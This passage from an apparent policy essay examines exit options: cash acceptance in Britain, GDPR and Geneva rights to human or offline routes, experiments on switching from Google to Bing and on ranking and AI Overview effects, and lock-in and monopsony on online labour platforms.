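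LINK also reports that 14% of the businesses had gone cashless within the past year. That would be a very fast decline in cash acceptance, but there are reasons to be cautious about the figure. Only 4% of the businesses still taking cash planned to stop in the next two years. Those businesses also said that 46% of their in-person transactions were in cash, whereas the retail trade body put the share at 20% in 2023. LINK has an interest in cash remaining useful, and its sample left out sole traders and large companies. In the euro area, by contrast, acceptance among businesses with physical premises rose from 90% in 2024 to 92% in 2026, according to Banque de France's *Cash remains most widely accepted payment method in euro area* (2026).

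Having cash refused matters much more to some people than to others. The Bank of England asked consumers what happened when they came across a cash-free shop. Most paid another way, but 8% had to go to a different shop and 6% went without the item, according to the government's response to the Treasury Committee. Someone without a bank account cannot pay another way. One person at a private meeting with the committee had been unable to open an account because of a poor credit rating, and every leisure centre in the area required either a payment card or a membership card that was available only to people with a bank account.

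*Stress-free spending* (Smith, 2026) describes a Bank of England survey of 2,074 disabled people, 21% of whom had come across businesses in the past year that would not take cash. Most respondents preferred contactless payment for everyday use, and some carried cash they did not intend to spend, because the thought of a payment failing distressed them. If cash became harder to use or get, 16% said they would feel less independent and 13% said they would go out less. These are predictions, and people might adapt better than they expect.

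An average acceptance rate would miss some of these losses. Wayne Crocker of Mencap Cymru, a learning disability charity, told the committee that when one café goes cashless there is usually another, but a town often has only one theatre. Suppose two towns each have ten businesses, eight of which take cash. In the first, the two that refuse cash are cafés, and three other cafés accept it. In the second, they are the only pharmacy and the only car park. Both towns have an acceptance rate of 80%, but only in the second do people who rely on cash lose access to a type of service. A better measure would list the kinds of places people need and record whether each person has at least one of each within reach that takes cash.

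The Treasury Committee asked the government for annual reports on cash acceptance and a view on what level would be tolerable. The government declined, saying existing surveys were enough. It argues that better deposit services encourage shops to keep taking cash, and cites a pilot in which 92% of businesses using a banking hub said they were more likely to do so. The argument is plausible, but businesses that had already decided to stop taking cash would have had little reason to use a hub.

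### Rights to a human or an offline route

Other laws protect an alternative by giving each person a right to it. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

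Article 22 limits this right to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The Swiss canton of Geneva went further in June 2023, when 94% of voters approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. Such a right mainly binds public authorities, so it might protect a resident who wants to file a form on paper but not one who wants to pay a café in cash.

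| Alternative | What could be counted | Who counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash near home (UK) | People within the set distance; local gaps found and filled | The FCA, every six months |
| A human decision (GDPR) | Requests; days until someone with authority responds; decisions reversed | The GDPR requires no published count |
| A life offline (Geneva) | Public services available by counter, phone or post; extra cost and waiting time | The constitutional article requires no count |

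Companies normally have one month to respond to a request under Article 22, so they need to track the dates anyway. Publishing them is also feasible, because another EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes many online platforms report how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions, the median time they take to decide a complaint and how many decisions they reverse.

If reviewers overturn 2% of decisions, the system may be accurate, or the reviewers may be deferring to it, as officials often did with Telangana's ration algorithm. Independently checking a random sample of upheld decisions would help show which is true. Few requests, like few complaints, do not show that people are satisfied. Surveys reach some of the people who never make a request. In one that HM Treasury cites, 26% of British consumers found it difficult or impossible to reach the right person at their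 bank to resolve a query.

### The cost of a little-used fallback

Cash accounted for only 8% of British payments in 2025, according to Asian Trader's *Cash usage decline slows as consumer payment habits evolve*. Vans, counters and machines cost much the same to run however much people use them, so each cash payment becomes more expensive as cash use falls. Bank customers, including those who never enter a branch or hub, ultimately pay for both. Shops also pay to deposit cash, and 46% of businesses in LINK's survey spent over £50 a month doing so.

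Shops also pay to accept cards. The retail trade body's survey found that a shop pays an average of 2.58 pence to take a cash payment and 0.27% of the purchase price to take a debit card payment. At those averages, cash is cheaper for purchases above about £9.60. A small shop's costs may differ greatly, and these figures exclude what banks spend to keep the network running.

Defenders of cash reply that usage is the wrong test for a fallback, which is worth having even in years when nobody needs it. Smith notes that cash was the only way to pay at one major British retailer during a cyberattack in 2025. Positive Money (2025), which campaigns for cash, points to the power cuts in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. The Post Office's banking director also warned the Treasury Committee that restoring cash after shops have abandoned it could be expensive.

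Both sides' arguments fit into one inequality. Keeping cash usable is worthwhile if

$$B + pL > C$$

where $C$ is the yearly cost per person, $B$ the everyday benefit averaged over the whole population, $p$ the chance of a serious payment failure in a given year, and $L$ the loss per person that cash would prevent. Suppose $C$ is £12, $B$ is £4 and $L$ is £100. Cash then pays for itself if such a failure happens more often than about once in 12 years. The real values are uncertain. The FCA concluded that it could not reasonably put a figure on all the costs and benefits of its own rules, and an average would in any case give little weight to the few people for whom $B$ is very large.

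The size of $L$ also depends on whether the fallback would work during a disruption. LINK found that 54% of people would withdraw cash in a major disruption, but cash machines need electricity and a data connection, so a blackout could disable them along with the card readers. Only 17% of people keep a stash of cash at home, and even they would need a shop with a till, change and staff willing to take their notes. Partly for this reason, Sweden's central bank has called for a legal duty to accept cash for essential goods. The British government told the committee that it had no plans to compel businesses to accept cash.

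## Information: experiments that move people from one search engine to another

The British figures on cash show whether an alternative to card payments exists nearby, but not whether people would use it. In web search, anyone with a browser can switch from Google to Bing in a few seconds, for free. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide and has long argued that competition is "only a click away". To test why so few people switch, a group of economists paid some people to do so.

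### Paying Google users to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with desktop users in the United States. The researchers recruited participants in March and April 2024 through Prolific, a company that supplies people for online surveys, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension for that whole period and had used one engine consistently beforehand. About 96% of them used Google.

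The economists randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

| Group | Request | People | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Read how to change browser bookmarks | 52 | – | 1% |
| Active choice | Choose a default search engine, with guidance | 149 | – | 2.5% |
| Default change | Use Bing for two days for $10, with no reminder afterwards | 136 | 73% | 40% |
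| Switch bonus | Use Bing for 14 days for $1, $10 or $25, then choose again | 1,059 | 60% | 22% |

The shares for the switch bonus group leave out people for whom the economists altered Bing's results, a separate test described below.

Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect. In the active choice group, 1.2% of Google users switched, and Bing's share of searches rose from 0.7% to 1.9%. Because the group had 149 people, only about two switched, so the true switching rate could be two or three times as high, though it would still be small.

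Trying Bing had a much larger effect. When offered $10, 58% of Google users switched to Bing for two weeks. The economists then asked them to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. People in the active choice group had made the same unpaid choice without using Bing first, so the two weeks of experience probably explain most of the gap between 2.5% and 22%.

Opinions of Bing also improved. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), the average rating among people who took the $10 rose by 0.53 from −1.43, which still favored Google. Among those who stayed with Bing and answered an exit survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The first answer suggests that they had corrected a mistaken belief, and the second that they had formed a habit. Habit could equally explain why other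 people stay with Google.

In the default change group, 81% accepted the $10. Among those who complied, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week and 46% after two months. When the economists asked people in this group why they were still using Bing, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

### Separating cost, belief and inattention

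A person may stay with a search engine because switching is a nuisance, because she wrongly believes the alternative is worse, or because she never thinks about it. She may also simply prefer it. Allcott and colleagues built a model to separate these explanations. In simplified notation, the share of people who leave their browser's default engine is

$$s = (1-\varphi)\,S(b - c)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the share of people who never consider the choice, $b$ is how good people believe the alternative is compared with the default, and $c$ is the switching cost. $S$ is the share of attentive people who would choose the alternative given $b$ and $c$, allowing for differences in taste. In the model, using the alternative for two weeks replaces a person's belief $b$ with the true difference in quality.

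Comparing the groups gives an estimate of each part:

- People in the active choice group had to pay attention and had help with the settings, so their choices mainly reflect $b$, how good they expected Bing to be.
- The gap between the control and active choice groups mostly reflects the switching cost, $c$.
- The gap between the active choice and switch bonus groups, once the payments had ended, shows how much experience changed people's view of Bing.
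- People in the default change group had to remember to switch back, whereas the economists prompted the switch bonus group to choose. The gap that remained between these two groups reveals $\varphi$.

Varying the payments made it possible to estimate these quantities in dollars. The switching cost, spread over time, was 0.4 cents per two weeks, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only 3.4 cents. About 34% of people never considered the choice. The median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after trying it. This 21-cent drop was small, but it was enough to change many people's choice because many were close to indifferent (even a $1 offer raised Bing's share to 31%).

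By this estimate, switching costs kept hardly anyone in the experiment on Google. A search user gives up little by leaving, unlike a worker who would lose her ratings if she left a staffing platform. People stayed with Google because they preferred it, had an untested belief about Bing, or weren't paying attention to the choice.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated the US desktop market under different conditions. The last column shows the estimated benefit to users, in dollars per person per year.

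| Simulated change | Bing's share | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | – |
| Everyone pays attention and switching costs nothing | 11% | $5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 20% | $0.32 |
| Both of these | 24% | $5.92 |
| A choice screen on Chrome | 12% | $0.07 |
| Bing as the default on every browser | 50% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 26% | $0.06 |

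Market share is a poor guide to whether people have the search engine they want. If everyone paid attention, Bing's share would barely change, because about as many Chrome users would move to Bing as Edge users would move to Google. Yet nearly all of the $5.47 benefit would go to Edge users, whose browser defaults to Bing, though some would prefer Google. Making Bing the default everywhere would leave about 46% of Chrome users on Bing, although only 18% would choose it if they knew both engines and paid attention.

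The estimates changed only slightly from the first version of the paper, by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025).

| Estimate | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google users who switched when asked to choose | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Bing users who switched when asked to choose | 16% | 14% |
| People paid to switch who kept Bing | 33% | 33% |
| Payment the median Chrome user needs for two weeks | $3.06 | $3.20 |
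| Bing's share if everyone is attentive and informed | 26% | 24% |

The often-quoted rise of 1.1 percentage points under active choice comes from the 2025 version.

Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow work at Stanford University, Juan Camilo Castillo and Leon Musolff at the University of Pennsylvania, and Tobias Salz at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff previously worked at Microsoft Research, and Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation. The economists write in ProMarket that Microsoft, which owns Bing, supplied data but had no right to review the paper.

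The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general. People who take surveys for money may also be unusually willing to switch search engines for $10. The experiment did not include phones, where changing the default may be harder.

### An alternative people have never tried

Any of 100 Google users like those in the experiment could open Bing today. If someone asks them to choose a default search engine, about one switches to Bing. If someone first offers them $10 to try Bing, 58 accept, and about 19 of those 58 keep using it.

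Counting the available alternatives would suggest that all 100 people have somewhere to go. That is true if Google fails for an afternoon, since nearly everyone could use Bing in the meantime. But the count overstates how readily people would leave if Google slowly got worse, because someone who has never tried Bing and expects it to be bad has little reason to switch. Counting switchers understates people's willingness to leave, because it includes one person and omits about 18 others who would have been content with Bing. A survey of exit options should therefore ask both whether a person could reach each alternative and when she last used it.

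The experiment also tested what happens when a search engine gets worse. For about half of the people offered $10, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page, putting the best ones last. These people rated the relevance of Bing's results lower than the others did, and about as low as Google users had expected before trying Bing. After the payments ended, Bing's share was 3.4 percentage points lower among them than among the others, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a fall of up to 9 points would also fit the data. The risk of losing customers, which Hirschman thought could discipline a declining supplier, looks weak here.

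### Choice screens and an experiment on phones

The European Union requires some devices and browsers to show a choice screen, which asks people to pick a search engine instead of accepting a default. *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) reviewed earlier choice screens and measured the effect of the EU's Digital Markets Act on Google Search and the Chrome browser. Market shares typically shifted by less than 2%, about what one would expect from the American experiment.

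In *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, Cooper and Arnao (2026) use this evidence to argue that choice screens alone have failed to change the market in Europe. They work at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and want regulators to restrict the payments Google makes to be the default search engine. They note that the same issue now affects AI assistants, since Apple has agreed to use Google's Gemini model for AI features on iPhones.

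The institute also hosts the plan for a larger experiment, which Kandula, Cohney and Mayer describe in *Competition by Design*. The researchers are at Princeton University and the University of Melbourne, though the study is sometimes attributed to Georgetown. The plan has 15 conditions, six on desktop computers and nine on iPhones, and the paper reports no results yet. The researchers change participants' search engine or offer them a choice, then record their searches at that point and again after a delay to see whether any change lasts.

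Several pairs of conditions would extend the Google and Bing experiment:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Changing engine and keeping it for at least seven days, or changing with no set period | Whether a week's experience makes people stay |
| A list of five engines in the usual order, or with Google last | Whether position on the screen affects the choice |
| A list with Google, or the same list without it | How many people return to Google after having to pick something else |
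| Information about DuckDuckGo, a rival engine, or a setting that makes it the default | Whether reading about an alternative can replace using it |

On iPhones, a small program can change the default search engine automatically, whereas Allcott and colleagues had to guide people through the settings. Participants in a related project, Princeton University's *Search Engine Engagement Study*, take part on the smartphone they use most and must delete the Google app, if they have it, to continue. Those who rely most on the app may refuse, so the study could miss some of the most dependent people.

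Kandula and colleagues also plan to ask people how good they think each search engine is before and after using it. The answers are relevant to the American case against Google, in which a federal court ruled in 2024 that the company had unlawfully monopolised search. In September 2025 the court limited Google's default agreements to one year and ordered it to share certain search data with competitors. If people rate rivals much higher after using them, giving those rivals better data may do little, because most people will never find out that the rivals have improved. Allcott and colleagues reached that conclusion by simulating data sharing, which left Google's market share unchanged. They call the simulation speculative because it relies on strong assumptions about how extra data improves search results.

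### How far a ranking can steer clicks

Choosing a search engine is one decision, but the engine then influences thousands of smaller ones by putting some pages above others. Performative power measures how far a platform can change what people do by changing its algorithm. It is defined as

$$PP = \sup_{a \in A} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{a_0}(q) - z_a(q) \rVert_1$$

Here $a_0$ is the present arrangement of results, $A$ is a set of other arrangements the platform could use, and $Q$ is a set of searches. The outcome $z$ might be 1 if the person clicks a particular page and 0 otherwise. For each alternative arrangement, the formula averages the change in outcome across all searches, then takes the largest average. If people always clicked the page they preferred, wherever it appeared, performative power would be zero.

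Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how the arrangement of a results page affects what people click, without Google's help. They built a browser extension called Powermeter that could change the page before the user saw it. For each search, it randomly chose either the normal page or one of six alternatives. Some swapped two results, and others hid advertisements or the boxes that display products for sale. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

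People clicked the first result 43% of the time on the normal page and 24% of the time when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points, so performative power over that result was at least 0.27. It could be higher, because the researchers tried only mild changes and Google could make larger ones.

Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. The next table covers only the 3.2% of cases in which Google normally showed a shopping box.

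| Change to the page | Share of its clicks the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, with shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

The researchers chose these changes because of a 2017 decision in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites and giving its own shopping service a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

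To estimate what such a change could do to one website, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that 80% of the visitors referred to it come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. They assume an average loss of 0.53 for those two positions, slightly below the 66% they measured for the first. Google could then redirect

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.53 \approx 0.30$$

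or about 30% of the site's referred visitors.

This measures power in Emerson's sense, but it doesn't measure how much searchers lose. Suppose a bus company's timetable fell from first to second in the search results, below a ride app. At the average rates, searchers would open the timetable in 19 fewer of every 100 searches, though they could all still scroll down to it. Some would have been just as happy with the ride app, while others might never learn that the bus ran. To tell these groups apart, a researcher would have to ask people afterwards what they had known about their options.

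People also clicked Google's own first choice more often than other results moved to the top, so relevance still mattered. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for other groups. The experiment also changed single searches at random. If a search engine promoted poor results for months, people might learn to look further down the page.

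### When the search engine answers the question itself

Google now often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its list of links. In 2025 the Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked a link to another website 8% of the time when a summary appeared and 15% of the time when it did not. Google disputed the method. The comparison could mislead if summaries mostly appear for simple questions, where people would not have clicked a link anyway.

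Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by hiding the summaries from a randomly chosen group. They recruited 1,065 Chrome users in the United States in January 2026. For 374 of them, a browser extension removed every AI Overview for two weeks and moved the links up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as normal. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search page or were unsure.

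Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary made 0.38 visits to other websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary the extension had hidden, a reduction of 38%. With the summary, 72% of searches led to no such visit, compared with 54% without it. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. A June 2026 revision put the reduction in visits at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

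Simply comparing searches with and without a summary would have given a result close to the experiment's. In the group using Google as normal, searches with a summary led to an average of 0.38 visits and those without one to 0.63, a gap of 40%. In this sample, at least, differences between the questions explain little of that gap.

At these rates, 100 searches, 42 of them with a summary, lead to about 52 visits to websites, compared with about 62 if there were no summaries. Websites lose roughly one in six visits from Google, and would lose more if summaries appeared more often.

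A search can succeed without a click. Someone who wants to know when the clocks change can read the answer on the results page and leave satisfied, which search engineers call "good abandonment". More clicks can therefore mean that people have to work harder for the same answer. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a ranking system that improved the click figures while the estimated number of good abandonments fell.

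Agarwal and Sen therefore also asked people about their experience. People with and without summaries reported the same satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Hiding the summaries works like a removal test, and people reported managing just as well without them. Agarwal and Sen did not test whether people got correct answers, so either group could have been better informed without knowing it.

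In the short run, readers keep all their options because the links remain on the page. In the longer term, websites may lose income from visitors and close or charge for access, which would leave the summary with fewer sources and readers with fewer places to check it. A two-week experiment is too short to detect this. Websites also can't easily keep their content out of the summaries. Cooper and Arnao cite studies in which at most a few per cent of sites, and under 1% in some samples, block Google's main crawler, which collects pages for its search engine. The UK competition authority has proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI features while staying in search. Cooper and Arnao support stronger controls but warn that the proposal leaves key terms undefined and that publishers could not check whether Google complied.

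Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions that restored Google's plain links. PPC Land reports that those who remained rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale than the normal group did. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so the true difference may be larger.

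## Work: lock-in on online labour platforms

A worker who moves from one online labour platform to another usually has to leave behind her ratings, which often determine what she earns. This makes switching harder than moving from Google to Bing, which takes almost no effort. *Lock-In Effects in Online Labor Markets* (Ciotti, Hornuf and Stenzhorn, 2025) reports an experiment on how many more workers would leave a platform if they could take their ratings with them.

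### An experiment with portable ratings

The economists recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where employers post small online tasks, such as labelling a picture, often for a few cents. The final sample was 1,622 workers in the United States, who took part in February 2021. Each worker entered an invented labour market with two platforms. In each of seven to ten rounds, she chose a platform, counted the zeros in a string of digits, and received a rating from 1 to 5. Each task paid 10 cents, rising to 15 cents if her average rating so far on that platform was above 3.5 and 20 cents if it was above 4.5.

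Nobody paid a fee in the first three rounds, so that workers had time to build up a rating. From the fourth round on, there was a 25% chance each round that the platform would start charging 1 or 5 cents a task. A random half of the workers could take their rating to the other platform, and the rest had to start there without one. The economists also randomly varied whether both platforms charged the same fee or only the one the worker was using did.

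Suppose a worker has a top rating on a platform that introduces a 5-cent fee, while the other platform charges nothing. If she does perfect work throughout, her pay is as follows.

| | Stay | Move with ratings | Move without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next task | 15 cents | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| Each task after that | 15 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |

Without portable ratings, she loses money on the first task and gains on every later one, so moving pays off if she has at least three tasks left. Her lock-in is therefore mild compared with that of the warehouse worker, who might need years to rebuild a record of 400 shifts.

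### Who left, and why

Of the 1,622 workers, 1,349 faced a fee at some point. The table gives the share who switched platforms.

| | Ratings stay behind | Ratings move too |
|---|---|---|
| All workers, before the fee | 18.3% | 30.7% |
| All workers, when the fee began | 23.3% | 54.5% |
| Rating above 4.5, when the fee began | 14.6% | 55.8% |
| Rating of 3.5 to 4.49, when the fee began | 20.5% | 46.9% |
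| Rating below 3.5, when the fee began | 75.6% | 58.2% |

The fee raised the switching rate by 5 percentage points when workers' ratings stayed behind and by almost 24 points when the ratings moved with them. Few of the best-rated workers left unless they could take their ratings along, because they had the most to lose. Poorly rated workers were more likely to leave when their ratings stayed behind, because moving then wiped out a bad record.

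Portable ratings affected pay in the same uneven way. Participants earned an average of $1.36 from the tasks, plus $1 for taking part. Among those who faced a fee, portability raised earnings by about 7 cents for workers who finished with a rating above 4.5 and lowered them by about 13 cents for those who finished below 3.5. It made no detectable difference for workers in between. A right to carry ratings would therefore make leaving a platform a better option for good workers, but could deprive others of a fresh start. If transfer were optional, workers could leave a bad record behind, but employers might then treat a missing record as a bad sign.

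Ciotti and colleagues tried to separate the effect of money from that of a sense of unfairness. Of the 417 people who would earn more on their next task if they switched, 78.4% did so, compared with 20.8% of the 932 who would earn the same or less. The economists interpret the second group's switching as a protest against the fee and attribute the difference of 57.6 percentage points to money.

Fairness mattered to some workers, but the estimate that a fifth of them switched in protest at the fee is probably too high. About 24% had switched before there was any fee, and the questionnaire showed that curiosity and boredom made switching more likely. Only 39.7% of those counted as protesters said they had found the fee unfair, compared with 27.5% of everyone else.

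Among workers who stood to gain from leaving, 80.1% left when they could take their ratings with them and 72.6% left when they could not, a small difference that could be due to chance. Non-portable ratings kept workers on the platform mostly by removing the gain from leaving.

Whether a fee is introduced all at once or in steps may also matter. When only their own platform charged a fee, 61.9% of workers left if it went straight to 5 cents. If it charged 1 cent first, 16.7% of the remaining workers left when the fee rose to 5 cents. Those remaining workers had already stayed through the first fee and may have been less inclined to move in the first place, so the difference doesn't establish that platforms can raise fees unnoticed in small steps.

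Few platforms accept ratings earned on other platforms. Amazon once let sellers import theirs from eBay, but stopped after eBay threatened to sue. The GDPR gives people a right to take their personal data to another service, but under current interpretations this right doesn't cover ratings, because customers provide them.

### How many workers leave when pay falls

Switching rates are hard to compare across markets, because a 5-cent fee on a 20-cent task is a much larger cut than most workers ever face. Economists instead use the labour supply elasticity, which relates the change in work supplied to the change in pay:

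$$e = \frac{\text{percentage change in work supplied}}{\text{percentage change in pay}}$$

If an employer cuts pay by 1% and loses 4% of its labour, the elasticity $e$ is 4. If it loses only 0.1%, $e$ is 0.1. When the elasticity is low, an employer can pay less and keep nearly all its workers, like the staffing company that cuts its rates by a tenth and loses almost no one. Economists call this monopsony power.

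*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) used two methods to estimate an elasticity of around 0.1 on Mechanical Turk. The first used data on about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017, including how long each batch stayed on the site. If workers respond to pay, they should take well-paid tasks sooner. Since well-paid tasks may also be harder, the economists used machine learning to predict both pay and duration from each task's description and other features. They then measured whether tasks that paid more than predicted were also taken sooner than predicted. This gave an elasticity of about 0.08.

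They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had offered people different amounts at random. In one, 1,800 workers were offered 3, 4 or 5 cents to label a product review as positive or negative, and none could see the other offers. At 3 cents, 357 of 600 accepted, compared with 371 of 600 at 5 cents, so raising pay by two-thirds increased acceptance by 4%. The five experiments together gave an elasticity of 0.14.

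### From elasticity to a worker's share

A textbook formula turns the elasticity into the share of a worker's output that she receives as pay. Suppose each unit of work is worth $v$ to the employer, who pays $w$ for it, and workers supply $L(w)$ units at that pay. The employer's profit is

$$(v - w)\,L(w)$$

Raising pay attracts more work, but the employer then pays more for all the work it was already getting. Profit is highest when the gain and the cost balance:

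$$(v - w)\,L'(w) = L(w)$$

Because $e = w L'(w)/L(w)$, this rearranges to

$$\frac{v - w}{w} = \frac{1}{e} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{w}{v} = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

Here $v$ is the worker's marginal product, the value that one more unit of her work adds.

| Elasticity | Work lost if pay falls by 1% | Pay as a share of marginal product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Mechanical Turk) | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
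| 4.27 (an estimate for Uber drivers) | 4.3% | 81% |
| Unlimited (perfect competition) | All of it | 100% |

By this formula, Mechanical Turk workers receive about 9 cents of each dollar they produce. Dube and colleagues' own estimate is less than 20%. They add the elasticity for attracting workers to the elasticity for keeping them, since an employer with a long job has to do both.

Neither figure should be taken literally, because nobody measured what the tasks were worth to employers. The formula calculates that value from pay, assuming that every employer pays the amount that maximises its profit. But many employers on Mechanical Turk are academic researchers, and some funders require them to pay a minimum rate. One of the five experiments asked people to think of uses for a brick. Of the 131 offered no pay, 68 accepted the task, compared with 82 of the 118 offered 25 cents. An employer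 that followed the formula would pay little or nothing for such a task, so its pay would be a poor guide to the task's value.

The elasticity also describes one employer's task, not the whole platform. A worker may accept a badly paid task because they haven't seen a better one, as Mechanical Turk does not let people sort tasks by hourly pay. Some people may also enjoy a particular task or not care about 2 cents. As with inattention in web search, staying doesn't prove that someone has no alternative. The estimate is good evidence that workers respond weakly to the pay on a given task, but these data can't be used to estimate how many would leave if Amazon cut pay across the whole site.

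### Uber drivers

Ride-hailing drivers appear to be much more mobile. The estimate of 4.27 comes from Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, which uses figures for Uber in the United States from around 2017. In the model, a driver's hourly earnings are

$$w = p\,\theta\,x$$

where $p$ is the price of an hour's ride, $\theta$ the share of the fare that the driver keeps and $x$ the fraction of her time with a passenger in the car. With a price of $43.59, a share of 66% and passengers 51% of the time, she earns about $14.70 an hour before paying for the car.

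The hours drivers supply to Uber are hard to measure because a driver can be logged in at home with no intention of working, or have a rival app open at the same time. Fisher instead infers how easily drivers leave from the commission Uber chooses, since a company whose drivers leave easily has to let them keep more of each fare. Uber's commission was about 34%. In the model, it would be about 15 percentage points lower if Uber had no power over drivers, which implies an elasticity of 4.27 and a markdown of about a fifth.

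Fisher estimates that capping the commission at the lower rate would raise drivers' hourly earnings by 14%. The gain is smaller than the markdown suggests because Uber would raise fares in response, and drivers would then wait longer for passengers.

All of this assumes that Uber had found the commission that maximised its profit. If it was keeping its commission low to attract drivers while it grew, drivers were less mobile than the estimate of 4.27 suggests. The model passed one test on later data. In 2021 Seattle set minimum pay for the time drivers spend with passengers, and Uber raised its prices by 40%. The model implied that earnings per hour would fall by 11%, and Uber reported a fall of 10%, though the company has an interest in showing that such rules backfire.

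Fisher's elasticity describes how much work Uber drivers give one company over the long run, while the Mechanical Turk figure describes whether someone picks up a single task worth a few cents. The two figures therefore don't show that Mechanical Turk workers are 40 times more trapped than Uber drivers.

### Working for several platforms

A driver can leave an app most easily if she already uses a second one. About 39% of American gig workers did two or more types of gig job in 2021, up from 14% in 2016, according to figures cited in *Managing Multihoming Workers in the Gig Economy* (Allon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). That count would include someone who drives passengers and delivers food, but not someone who drives for both Uber and Lyft.

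Allon and colleagues studied how ride-hailing drivers in New York switch between rival companies. They combined one platform's private records with the city's public trip data to model when drivers stay, switch or stop for the day. They estimate that 66.59% of the platform's drivers work for more than one company more often than not. These drivers may not be typical, because the platform guarantees them an hourly rate while they are available, which few other platforms do.

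Such drivers have an advantage over the Google users who had never tried Bing, because they already have an account with the alternative and know what it pays. But a second app helps only if it offers better terms. In the portable-ratings experiment, the rise in switching came mostly from workers whose other platform charged no fee. Workers had little reason to move when both platforms charged the same fee.

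Platforms also try to hold on to drivers who work for rivals. Allon and colleagues simulated several methods:

- Guaranteed hourly pay greatly reduces switching, because drivers react strongly to short spells of low earnings.
- Bonuses for an unbroken run of jobs also discourage drivers from leaving.
- Making it slower to log off, for instance by adding buttons or requiring notice, can backfire and push drivers to a rival earlier in the day.

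A platform can keep drivers by guaranteeing their pay, which they want, or by slowing their exit, which only makes leaving harder. Data on how long drivers stay would not distinguish the two. Researchers could do so by surveying drivers on what share of their income comes from each app and how much of that income they could replace within a month if their main account closed. A driver who earns half her income from each of two apps is in a much stronger position than one who earns 95% from one and keeps the other for emergencies, but both count as working for several platforms.

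### Freelancers who set their own price

Other evidence suggests that online workers do quite well. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) analysed 170,556 job posts from one large platform between January 2008 and June 2010. The workers were freelancers, such as web developers, translators and administrative assistants, who bid for jobs at an hourly rate they chose. The economists estimate that each hour of work leaves the two sides better off by a total of $4.24 compared with not making the deal. Workers receive $1.97 of this surplus, or about 46%.

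Competition did not drive that share to nearly zero, even though about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs in a typical month. This was partly because employers see applicants as quite different from one another and partly because they consider few of them, 18 on average, before deciding. People who applied early faced less competition. On average, workers charged 28% more than the lowest rate they would have accepted.

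The 46% cannot be set directly against the Mechanical Turk estimate of less than 20%, because one is a share of the surplus and the other a share of everything the worker produces. A rough conversion is possible. Hired freelancers received about $9.05 an hour, the employer gained another $2.27, and the platform's 10% fee came to about $1. An hour's work was therefore worth about $12.30 to the employer, and the worker's pay was

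$$\frac{9.05}{12.30} \approx 74\%$$

of it. This is close to Fisher's figure for Uber and far above the one for Mechanical Turk. The freelancers set their own prices and do skilled work, while Mechanical Turk workers take or leave what an employer posts, so there is no contradiction in both results being roughly right.

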